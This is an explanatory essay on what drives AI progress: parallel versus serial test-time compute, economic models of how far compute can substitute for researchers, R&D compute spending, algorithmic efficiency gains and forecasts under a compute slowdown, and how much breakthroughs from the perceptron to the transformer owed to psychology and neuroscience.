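Mirtaheri and colleagues built a problem on which voting among many attempts is useless. The model gets a list of connections that form two separate paths, and must say which of two end points is on the same path as the starting point. They assumed that a model can only look up one point's neighbours at a time. If the paths are 100 connections long, an attempt that makes 49 lookups is right exactly half the time. Voting among a million such attempts is still no better than a coin toss, while one attempt with 99 lookups always finds the answer. Real language models showed a similar pattern on puzzles of this type. But there are few practical problems on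 which a shorter attempt is no better than guessing.

The results on ordinary benchmarks are mixed. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested five models on three sets of reasoning problems. With the same number of tokens, attempts that built on earlier ones beat a vote among independent attempts in 95.6% of the comparisons. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that voting barely helped a model carry out long sequences of simple steps, while written reasoning helped greatly. But *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning did not reliably help with questions that depend on knowing facts, which makes sense because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. In *Don't Overthink it* (2025), running several attempts and preferring the shorter ones worked better than an ordinary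 vote.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also includes the cost of choosing among the answers, which most earlier studies left out. The table shows its results and the average cost per task for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model.

| Method | Mathematics (60 problems) | Programming (100 problems) | Tasks in apps (160 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
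| One attempt | 76.7%, $0.051 | 99.0%, $0.013 | 48.7%, $0.020 |
| Two in parallel | 78.3%, $0.098 | 99.0%, $0.027 | 51.2%, $0.020 |
| Several in parallel, and the model chooses | 86.7%, $0.176 | 96.0%, $0.077 | 50.6%, $0.026 |
| The model reviews and revises its own work | 80.0%, $0.096 | 98.0%, $0.017 | 34.4%, $0.030 |

In mathematics, self-revision used about as much compute as two parallel attempts and solved one more problem out of 60, a negligible difference. The app tasks involve actions that the model can't undo, so the parallel methods drafted several plans and carried out only one. Stopping to review its work every two turns made the model much worse at these tasks. More serial steps don't help if the model uses them to abandon a good answer.

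Parallel attempts worked best where something other than the model could check them. The programming problems came with examples of correct output. When Yang and colleagues used those examples to choose among three saved programs, the five models they tested got 453 of 500 submissions right, compared with 376 when each model chose for itself. Much of that gap came from models failing to name a usable choice.

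Without a check like this, the value of extra attempts depends on whether they fail for the same reason. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this for groups of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In its example, parallel attempts do better when the correlation between their errors is 0 or 0.2, and one agent that thinks for longer does better when it is 0.5 or 0.8. These numbers come from a simplified model, not measurements. But copies of one language model have the same training, so they probably share many mistakes.

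Even with a perfect check, hard problems take many parallel attempts. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, four attempts give a 94% chance that at least one works. If the chance is one in a thousand, it takes about 700 attempts to reach a 50% chance of at least one success. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the same pattern across whole benchmarks, where the compute needed to solve each further problem often grows exponentially once the easy ones are solved.

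Serial reasoning takes time because each step depends on the one before. For image generation, *UniT* (2026) found that four successive versions of a picture were as good as the best of ten independent ones, but the ten can be generated at the same time. More GPUs can't remove the wait between successive versions, and GPU clock rates have barely risen since AlexNet.

### How far does this weaken the case for parallel machines?

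Waltz claimed that parallel machines give more speed for the same money. This held for recognising photographs and training networks, and those uses were enough for the breakthroughs of 2012 and 2017. It does not hold for a single long chain of reasoning, which a machine with a million processors may not finish much sooner than one with a thousand.

The brain, which Solomonoff and Waltz both offered as an argument for parallel machines, fits this division quite well. Schwartz estimated that its connections work about 100 times a second. Someone who recognises a face in half a second has time for only about 50 steps in a row, so the brain must do most of that work in parallel. A mathematician who spends a 40-hour week on a proof has time for about 14 million steps, and usually needs paper to keep track of them.

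Waltz blamed serial computers for the field's attachment to heuristic search. Language models that reason at length often search similarly, trying one approach in writing and backing up when it fails. They learned this from examples and practice instead of handwritten rules, and training them took enormous parallel computers.

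## Can more compute make up for fewer researchers, or the reverse?

A research group that loses staff can run more experiments, and a group short of computers can think harder about which experiments to run. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, described the trade-off with a standard equation from economics:

Y = A K^0.2 L^0.8

Y is the output of AI research, such as the number of papers published in a year. K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people in the workforce, and A is everything else that affects productivity. This A is unrelated to the A in the idea production function.

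Doubling the number of researchers raises the field's output by 74% (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74), while doubling compute raises it by only 15% (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). To double its output, the field would need 2.4 times as many researchers without adding compute, or 32 times as much compute without adding researchers.

So compute can make up for missing researchers in this equation, but it takes a lot of compute. A field that lost half its researchers would need 16 times the compute to maintain its output, while one that lost half its compute would need only 19% more researchers. However, the people AI Impacts surveyed in 2022 ranked compute above researchers.

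### Where the exponents come from

Douglas and Verstyuk derived 0.2 from income shares rather than by fitting it to the history of AI. According to a textbook result, if managers combine people and machines as cheaply as possible and markets are competitive, each input's exponent equals its share of income. In 2017, US organisations that provide scientific research and development services paid their employees about 80% of the value they added, which gives L an exponent of 0.8 and K an exponent of 0.2. In the US economy as a whole, the share not paid to employees is about 0.45.

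Their measures of the inputs are very broad. The workforce is everyone in US census data employed as a "computer systems analyst or computer scientist", and the compute is all the computing equipment US businesses own. This would not matter if AI's share of each had stayed constant, but its share of compute almost certainly rose. Nvidia's revenue was equivalent to 3% of US investment in computers in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

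The equation fits AI patents (R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit) and papers (0.88) much better than a language benchmark (0.71) or image recognition (0.66). Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while an index of benchmark results doubled every two and a half to three years. One set of exponents can't produce both rates unless something else changed, and Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's growing share of compute was part of that change.

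Even the good fits are weak evidence about breakthroughs, because more researchers would write more papers even if none of them had a new idea. The "AI winters", the slumps in funding and confidence of the 1970s and the years after 1987, don't stand out in these data, so breakthroughs may not either.

The same accounting method gives different exponents for different parts of the economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a labour share of about 70% for US research and development in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If compute accounts for all the rest, the two inputs trade places:

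| Source of the labour share | Exponent on researchers | Gain from twice the researchers | Gain from twice the compute | Compute needed to replace half the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research services | 0.8 | 74% | 15% | 16 times as much |
| All US research and development | 0.7 | 62% | 23% | 5 times as much |
| Developing AI models | 0.33 | 26% | 59% | 1.4 times as much |

The bottom row is probably closer to the truth for today's leading developers. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic expected total expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion for training its models. Training is 42% of that total, and its share would be higher if the cost of serving customers were excluded.

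### How easily can one replace the other?

Douglas and Verstyuk's equation has a strong assumption built in. However few researchers remain, enough compute can always make up for them. Economists drop this assumption by adding the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input replaces another:

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is total research effort, which replaces the number of researchers in the idea production function, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. Compute and researchers are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula is undefined, so economists use K^γ L^(1−γ) instead, as Douglas and Verstyuk do.

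Suppose the weights are equal, so γ is 0.5, and a laboratory starts with one unit of each input. It then gets ten times the research labour but no more compute. If σ is 2, its research effort becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or 4.3 times what it was. If σ is 0.5, research effort becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.8 times what it was.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Compute needed to replace half the researchers |
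|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 266-fold | 1.7 times as much |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | twice as much |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | no amount is enough |
| near 0 | no rise | no rise | no amount is enough |

With σ at 0.5, adding researchers without adding computers can never more than double research effort, because everyone ends up waiting for the same computers. Likewise, a laboratory that loses half its researchers can't make up for the loss, however many computers it buys.

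It isn't obvious which row describes AI. Researchers with time to think can design better experiments, discard bad ideas early and try the rest on small networks. But someone eventually has to test whether an idea works in a large network, and cleverness may not much reduce the compute that test needs.

### What four companies bought

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. If a company minimizes its costs, it uses σ% more compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, so σ can be estimated from how companies respond to prices.

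They got opposite answers depending on how they measured compute. With raw compute as the input, σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so compute and researchers were strong substitutes. With frontier experiments as the input, meaning the number of training runs the size of the company's main ones that its research compute could support, σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

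The same purchases can suggest that compute can replace researchers or that it can't, depending on how the price of compute is measured. Suppose that over several years the price of a unit of compute falls to a tenth, pay doubles and the largest training run grows a hundredfold. Compute is now 20 times cheaper relative to an employee. If companies respond by buying so much that compute takes a larger share of their spending, they are treating the two as substitutes. But an experiment on the scale of the largest training run now costs ten times as much, or five times as much relative to an employee. If companies spend a growing share of their money on something that is getting more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

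The disagreement is therefore about how large experiments need to be. If researchers can learn enough from experiments of a fixed size, they can run more of them as compute gets cheaper. But if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, researchers may be able to run no more of them than they could ten years ago.

Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of frontier experiments at one third throughout, although it is one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The R² of 0.98 doesn't make the estimate more credible, because training compute appears on both sides of the equation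 they fitted.

The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 with only the data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar in every check, but 0.89 is below 1, unlike the other two estimates. The headcounts include operations staff as well as researchers, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

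A year after Whitfill and Wu published their findings, Cunningham's group, which both had since joined, called those findings inconclusive. The group would like developers to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and see what each team achieves. Since that would be expensive, it suggests replacing some of the people with AI systems, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

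The survey would be cheap, but doubling the number of researchers is too small a change to settle much. With equal weights, it raises research effort by 46% if σ is 2 and by 33% if σ is 0.5, and few managers could tell those increases apart. Asking about ten times as many researchers would distinguish the two cases much better, though managers have even less experience with a change that large.

Ordinary company data won't easily replace such an experiment, because staff and compute have grown together. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves modelling this possibility for future work.

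### How much compute goes into experiments?

Whitfill and Wu's ratio of one to three now looks doubtful as well. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
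|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

At OpenAI, everything other than the final runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs. The earlier press report may have counted many unreleased models as training. That mistake would not affect either estimate of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside these companies knows whether it did.

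The remaining spending covers experiments, but also generating training data and developing models that the companies never release. The figures measure money rather than computation, and chips sit idle more often during research because jobs fail and people stop to fix them. The estimates for the two Chinese companies are also rough. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training cost, and that model could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

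Even so, developers clearly think it is worth spending several times the price of the final run to find out what works. A company that copies the leaders should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to tell. Epoch AI argues elsewhere that companies that copy the leaders have still had to pay for experiments.

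These shares show that AI research uses a great deal of compute, but they don't rule out replacing it with more researchers. Companies might run so many experiments because experiments are cheap compared with researchers' time.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Studying the ideas themselves gives better evidence that ideas and compute depend on each other. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that a developer could reach the same performance with about 1/22,000 of the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible.

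Researchers replaced the improvements in a small modern transformer with older methods and measured how much extra compute the network then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the move from the LSTM, a standard recurrent network, to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

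The gap widened when they asked for better performance. At a more demanding level of accuracy, the transformer was 29 times as efficient as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the amount of compute in a typical notable model of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Estimated factor at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 |
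| Better division of compute between network size and training data | 3.7 |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 |

A 3,360-fold gain is nearly twelve doublings, and more than ten of them come from the top two rows, where the gains grow with scale. Most of the transformer's value appeared only because developers kept buying more compute, and the same idea would have helped a tiny network far less.

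Growth in compute can also be mistaken for progress by researchers. Suppose a developer keeps the same transformer design for years and only makes the training runs larger. The design would seem to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with a slightly older transformer. Forecasting models that treat algorithmic progress as a single number, such as *GATE*, don't account for this difference.

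The figure of 3,360 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million weights, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better if researchers spent as many years tuning them as they have spent on transformers. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and they didn't test improvements in training data or anything invented after 2023. Still, when they varied the measured difference in scaling by 25% either way, the same two changes accounted for most of the gain.

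Gundlach and colleagues worry that researchers with little compute will overlook ideas like the transformer, because an idea that works well at scale may show only a modest gain in a small test. That would support a σ near zero. But their own experiments are partly evidence against this. They detected the transformer's growing advantage by comparing trends across networks of several sizes, all small enough for a university to train. However, they knew in advance which design had won, which greatly reduces the searching needed.

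### What if compute grows more slowly?

If ideas need growing compute, useful ideas should arrive more slowly when compute growth slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how a slowdown would affect the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

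In their main model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve only through experimental compute. Researchers don't appear at all. With s for the effect of training compute on the time horizon, and r for the returns to research effort, the growth rates are related by

growth of time horizon = s × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

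If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves everything in the brackets. The time horizon would then double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

OpenAI's spending projections imply such a slowdown from about 2028. On that path, AI systems would not be able to do tasks that take a person a month until 2033, whereas the old trend suggests 2029. If they have to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, the delay is seven years. These dates extrapolate the seven-month doubling time, so faster progress would make them all earlier.

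Whitfill and colleagues tested their assumption about how training compute affects time horizon on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same and only the compute changes. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as they expected, but it levelled off slightly for the largest models. If that flattening is real, a slowdown in compute growth would delay models' ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

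Compute growth had not slowed by 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But about a third of the growth since 2018 has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

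Leaving researchers out of the model is an extreme assumption, and Whitfill and colleagues relax it in a rough calculation. They let algorithms depend on both researchers and experimental compute, with σ equal to 1 and an exponent of 0.67 on researchers, and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of the 50% found without researchers. Including researchers changes the result little because staff has grown much more slowly than compute, and because research labour cannot replace the compute missing from the final training run.

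Hiring faster would help, but not by much. If compute growth dropped from fourfold to twofold a year, then with the same values, OpenAI's staff would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to keep the time horizon on its old path. After three years, OpenAI would need about 300 times as many people. If σ is well below 1, even that would not be enough.

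## Which breakthroughs came from the study of minds and brains?

The best way to check Waltz's claim that AI needs a science of the mind is to ask, for each breakthrough, what its inventors knew about minds and brains and how they used it. Economists can try to measure how well compute replaces researchers, but nobody can make a similar measurement for a science of the mind.

Three questions help show how much a method depended on psychology or neuroscience. Did its inventors credit those fields? Did the part they borrowed make the method work? Would somebody probably have found it anyway? Credit is easy to check, but inventors may cite research that didn't influence them and leave out research that did. Nobody can be certain what would have happened otherwise, but if engineers with no interest in the brain discovered the same method separately, that is good evidence that it didn't depend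 on studying the brain.

### The perceptron

In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) described one of the first neural networks that learned from experience. He was a psychologist who wanted to explain how a brain stores information and uses it to recognise things, and he published the paper in *Psychological Review*. He took his main assumptions from existing theories of the brain, especially those of the psychologist Donald Hebb and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who also wrote about psychology. According to these theories, the connections between nerve cells are largely random at birth, activity changes them, and similar sights come to activate the same cells.

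A perceptron has a "retina" of points that are either on or off, with random connections to a set of association units. A unit fires if the signals that excite it outweigh those that inhibit it by at least a set amount. The active units send signals to the possible responses, and the response with the strongest total signal suppresses the others. In the simplest version, each active unit that sends signals to the winning response gets stronger.

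Suppose a picture shown to a perceptron activates ten units for response A and ten for response B, all with a strength of 1. A wins by chance, and its ten units rise to a strength of 2, so the same picture now gives A a total of 20 and B a total of 10. A similar picture might activate six of the strengthened units and four others connected to A. A then gets 6 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 16 and B still gets 10, so the perceptron gives the new picture the same response.

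Rosenblatt's perceptron clearly depended on the borrowed idea that learning consists of changes in connections. But he had very little established science to borrow. He thought physiologists had an appreciable understanding only of how the senses detect things, and that accounts of memory were still mostly speculation. He also criticised earlier models of the brain as networks of logical switches, including Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 model. The historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that McCulloch and Pitts's framework was "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. The framework still gave later researchers the idea of computing with simple connected units.

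Somebody else would probably have invented a similar machine soon. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, electrical engineers at Stanford, introduced a unit that learned by adjusting its weights to reduce its squared error. Their method came from work on filters that adapt to remove noise from a signal. But they called the unit an adaptive neuron, so they had at least some knowledge of the brain.

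### Back-propagation

A network with one layer of adjustable weights is fairly easy to train, because each weight affects the answer directly. Training a network with several layers requires working out how much each earlier weight contributed to an error in the output. Back-propagation does this with the chain rule of calculus, working backwards from the output.

A simple network might have one input, one unit in the middle and one output. If the input is 1, the first weight is 2 and the second is 3, the middle unit's value is 2 and the output is 6. The right answer is 5, so the output is too high by 1. The correction for the second weight is proportional to the error times the middle unit's value, or 1 × 2 = 2. For the first weight, it is proportional to the error times the second weight times the input, or 1 × 3 × 1 = 3. If each weight falls by a hundredth of these amounts, the weights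 become 1.97 and 2.98, and the output falls to about 5.87. Real networks have many more units and apply a nonlinear function to each unit's total, which adds another factor to each product.

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in *Nature* in 1986. Rumelhart was a psychologist and a leader of the parallel distributed processing (PDP) group, which tried to explain human thought as the joint activity of many simple units. But the three admitted that the method wasn't a plausible model of how brains learn. In the example, the correction to the first weight depends on the strength of the second, and nobody knew how a nerve cell could get that information.

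Much of the mathematics came from other fields. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson used similar calculations around 1960 to find the best flight paths for aircraft and rockets. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, published the general method in 1970 in a thesis about rounding errors. Paul Werbos described it in a 1974 Harvard thesis on forecasting in the social sciences, and later proposed using it to train neural networks. But Werbos said he got the idea from Sigmund Freud's early theory of energy flowing between nerve cells, so psychology had some influence here too.

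The PDP group's own contribution was to show what such networks could learn. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and two colleagues at DeepMind credit the group with first appreciating what back-propagation meant for the study of intelligence. Hinton presented an example to the Cognitive Science Society in 1986. He trained a network on the relationships among 24 people in two family trees, and the network represented each person by the activity of six units. He did not specify what the units should stand for, but some of them came to represent a person's generation or branch of the family.

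Today's language models also represent words as lists of numbers learned from examples. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues built an early neural language model around 2000 and credited Hinton's work. This is probably cognitive science's clearest contribution to current AI, and it concerns how networks represent things, not the algorithm that trains them.

### Convolutional networks

AlexNet and LeCun's digit reader were both convolutional networks, a design that goes back to experiments on cats. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the cats' visual cortex. Some, called simple cells, responded to light in one small region of the retina, often to a bar or edge at a particular angle. Others, called complex cells, responded to the same kind of line over a wider area.

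Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, used this arrangement in his Neocognitron in 1980. Units that detected small features alternated with units that tolerated small shifts in a feature's position. Later layers combined simple features into more complicated ones. LeCun and his colleagues kept the small regions and the successive layers but trained the whole network with back-propagation.

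In both designs, the units within a group share their weights, so the group detects the same feature everywhere in the image. The first layer of LeCun's 1989 network had 768 units, each connected to 25 pixels. If every unit had its own weights, the layer would have had 19,200 weights to learn. Because the units formed 12 groups with shared weights, it had only 300, plus one extra adjustable number per unit. The network could therefore learn from far fewer examples.

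This part of the design contradicts what Hubel and Wiesel found, and a network that copied the cortex faithfully would have lost the saving in weights. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) went back to their 1959 paper and found that simple cells were not shifted copies of each other. Their regions differed in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field, a large spread given that sharp central vision covers only about 1 degree. Hubel and Wiesel reported in a later paper that the regions also get larger away from the centre of vision.

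Convolutional networks took their local detectors and layers from studies of the brain, but not the weight sharing that made them so practical. Fukushima credited the brain recordings, but engineers might have arrived at something similar without them, because they already processed images by sliding one small filter over every position, for instance to find edges. Stacking such filters and letting the computer learn them is a fairly natural next step, although it may seem so only in hindsight.

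### Temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. A reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, so the system needs a way to measure its progress in the meantime. Temporal-difference (TD) learning solves this by having the system learn from changes in its own predictions. TD learning grew out of experiments on conditioning, in which animals learn that one event predicts another.

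In the late 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise predicted a shock, and then presented the noise and a light together before the shock. The rats learned little about the light, although a shock followed it every time. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 with a rule in which animals learn only when surprised. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto began with models of the same kind of learning, and Sutton published the general theory of temporal-difference (TD) learning in 1988.

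| | Rescorla–Wagner | Temporal-difference learning |
|---|---|---|
| When the prediction changes | after each trial | at each moment within a trial |
| Update rule | V ← V + η (R − V_total) | V(t) ← V(t) + η [R(t+1) + d V(t+1) − V(t)] |
| Source of surprise | the outcome differs from the prediction | the outcome plus the next prediction differs from the present prediction |

V is the predicted outcome, R is the actual outcome, and η (eta) is the learning rate. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, V belongs to one signal, and V_total is the sum of the predictions from all the signals present. If the noise already predicts the shock fully, V_total equals R, so V for the light does not change. In the TD rule, t marks the moment, and d is a discount between 0 and 1 that gives later outcomes less weight.

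The two rules differ when a signal predicts another signal. Suppose a dog has learned that a light means food, so the light has a V of 1. An experimenter then plays a tone before the light and gives no food. With a learning rate of 0.1, the Rescorla–Wagner rule subtracts the total prediction of 1 from the outcome of 0, which lowers the tone's value from 0 to −0.1. With no discount, the TD rule subtracts the tone's prediction of 0 from the light's prediction of 1, which raises the tone's value to 0.1. Animals in such experiments learn to respond to the tone, at least at first. Hassabis and colleagues consider this effect, called second-order conditioning, especially relevant to how TD learning developed.

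Gershman doubts that conditioning experiments did much to inspire the TD algorithm. Sutton and Barto published papers on conditioning in 1981 and 1990 that drew on largely the same experiments, but only the second used the algorithm. If the experiments had been a powerful inspiration, he argues, it should have appeared in 1981. Between the two papers, Sutton and Barto solved the engineering problem, and their solution then improved the model of animal conditioning.

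This shows that the conditioning experiments weren't enough on their own, but they could still have been important. The 1981 model already learned from the change in its output from one moment to the next, which is much of the idea behind TD learning. TD learning fits its source better than most methods in this history do, because it works by learning from successive predictions, as conditioning suggested.

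Even so, engineers had found parts of it separately. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program adjusted its evaluation of a position to match its evaluation of positions a few moves later. Ian Witten published a rule very close to TD learning in a 1977 paper on automatic control. Sutton and Barto pointed out in 1981 that the Rescorla–Wagner rule was essentially the one Widrow and Hoff had published twelve years before it.

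### The transformer, scale and checkable answers

Recent breakthroughs seem to owe less to the study of minds and brains. "Attention Is All You Need" cites no psychology or neuroscience, and it justifies the transformer partly by how well it uses parallel hardware. But the transformer's central operation is called attention, which suggests a link to psychology, and Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *The Incomplete Bridge* that research on human selective attention inspired it. They cite Colin Cherry, who in 1953 played people a different message in each ear and found that they could follow one but noticed little of the other.

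The resemblance is slight, because Cherry's listeners had to ignore most of what reached them, while a transformer compares every word with every other word and can draw on all of them. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who introduced attention for translation with two colleagues in 2014, gave another account of its origin in an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published ten years later. Bahdanau wrote that he had remembered how his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts during translation exercises at school, an observation about his own mind that hardly required cognitive science. Bengio, one of the colleagues, suggested the word "attention" late in the writing of the paper.

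The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers as unlike brains because they have no internal dynamics and cannot tell time. The new part of their design owes little to the study of minds, but they still rely on older ideas that owe a good deal to it, including layers of simple units, words represented as learned lists of numbers, and learning by back-propagation.

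A second recent discovery was that performance improves predictably with scale. Jared Kaplan, a physicist, and his colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of its size, its training data and its compute. They found this by training many networks and measuring the results. The exponent for size was 0.076, which means that a model with ten times as many weights has about 16% less error, if nothing else limits it. A group at Baidu had reported similar patterns in 2017. Psychologists have long known that human skill also improves roughly as a power of practice, but they couldn't have found the exponent for a language model by measuring people.

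Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has the most mixed origins. DeepSeek used it to train its R1 models, released in January 2025. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks the final answers. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and each right attempt earns a reward of 1 while each wrong one earns 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. DeepSeek rescales these scores, then changes the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. One version, which began without human-written examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6% to 71% on problems from an American mathematics competition.

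DeepSeek's method trains a model on the difference between actual and expected rewards, which resembles Rescorla and Wagner's model of animal learning. But it has no separate network to predict future rewards, so it does not use the TD rule. The expected reward is the average over all the attempts at the problem. The method was new because it combined a capable language model with automatic checking, and neither came from studying animals.

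### The case for a large debt

Hassabis and colleagues think the study of minds and brains has contributed more to AI, and more recently. They argue that the space of possible designs for an intelligent machine is vast and that very few of them would work, so it makes sense to study the brain, the only existing proof that such a design is possible. They want to borrow the brain's algorithms and ways of representing information, not copy its nerve cells in detail, and they count psychology as part of neuroscience. They also argue that if neuroscientists find the brain using an algorithm AI researchers already have, that algorithm is probably worth more effort.

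Hassabis and colleagues grant that AI researchers seem less engaged with neuroscience than they once were, but think many have borrowed from it without saying so. One of their main examples is DeepMind's system that learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels. It stored past experiences and trained on a random mixture of them, because successive moments in a game are too alike to learn from reliably. They write that theories of memory directly inspired this technique, which is called experience replay. According to these theories, the hippocampus, a part of the brain that stores new experiences quickly, replays them during rest so that other parts of the cortex can learn them gradually.

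However, Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay in 1992, in work on simulated robots, three years before the first of the papers Hassabis and colleagues cite for the theory. DeepMind's researchers may well have thought of the hippocampus when they adopted this existing technique, and their Atari paper cites both Lin and the brain research.

Dropout, which AlexNet used, has a similarly uncertain origin. It switches off a random selection of units for each training example, so that no unit can rely too heavily on particular others. According to Hassabis and colleagues, the random firing of nerve cells motivated it. Hinton and his co-authors' main paper on dropout instead compares it to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes and so favours genes that work well in many combinations. Both accounts credit dropout partly to biology, but only the first credits it to the study of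 brains.

Other methods borrowed more closely from brain research but had less influence. Elastic weight consolidation keeps a network from forgetting an old task by slowing changes to the weights that matter most for it. Its inventors drew on evidence that the brain protects some connections in this way after learning, but the method has not become a standard part of training large language models. The review came out in July 2017, too early to cover the transformer, which had been introduced a month before and soon replaced several of the systems the review praised.

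All four authors worked at DeepMind, which was founded on the idea that building intelligence and understanding the brain are one project. They knew better than most what their colleagues had been reading, but they also had a reason to find the connection important. Gershman, a Harvard psychologist, doubts that researchers can discover principles just by observing the brain, because they need a theory to know what to look for. He points out that many of the theories neuroscientists use came from other fields, such as information theory and statistics, and concludes that ideas have flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

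### What AI researchers cite

Citation counts cover far more papers than any list of famous examples, though in much less detail. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) used the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications, to trace AI's citations from 1950 onwards in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*. They found that AI researchers now cite mathematics and computer science most heavily, and described a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science". According to the blog post *After 1990 AI stopped citing work in psychology* (2024), their chart shows psychology's share peaking in the mid-1960s and falling steadily until 1990.

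The post's title overstates the decline. Two later studies found that AI researchers still cite psychology, though not very often.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, examined 3.1 million citations in about 77,000 papers on natural language processing, the part of AI concerned with human language. Computer science received 81.8% of the citations, linguistics 7.6% and psychology 2.6%. Computer science's share rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. They also calculated a diversity index:

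diversity = 1 − (sum of the squared shares of all cited fields)

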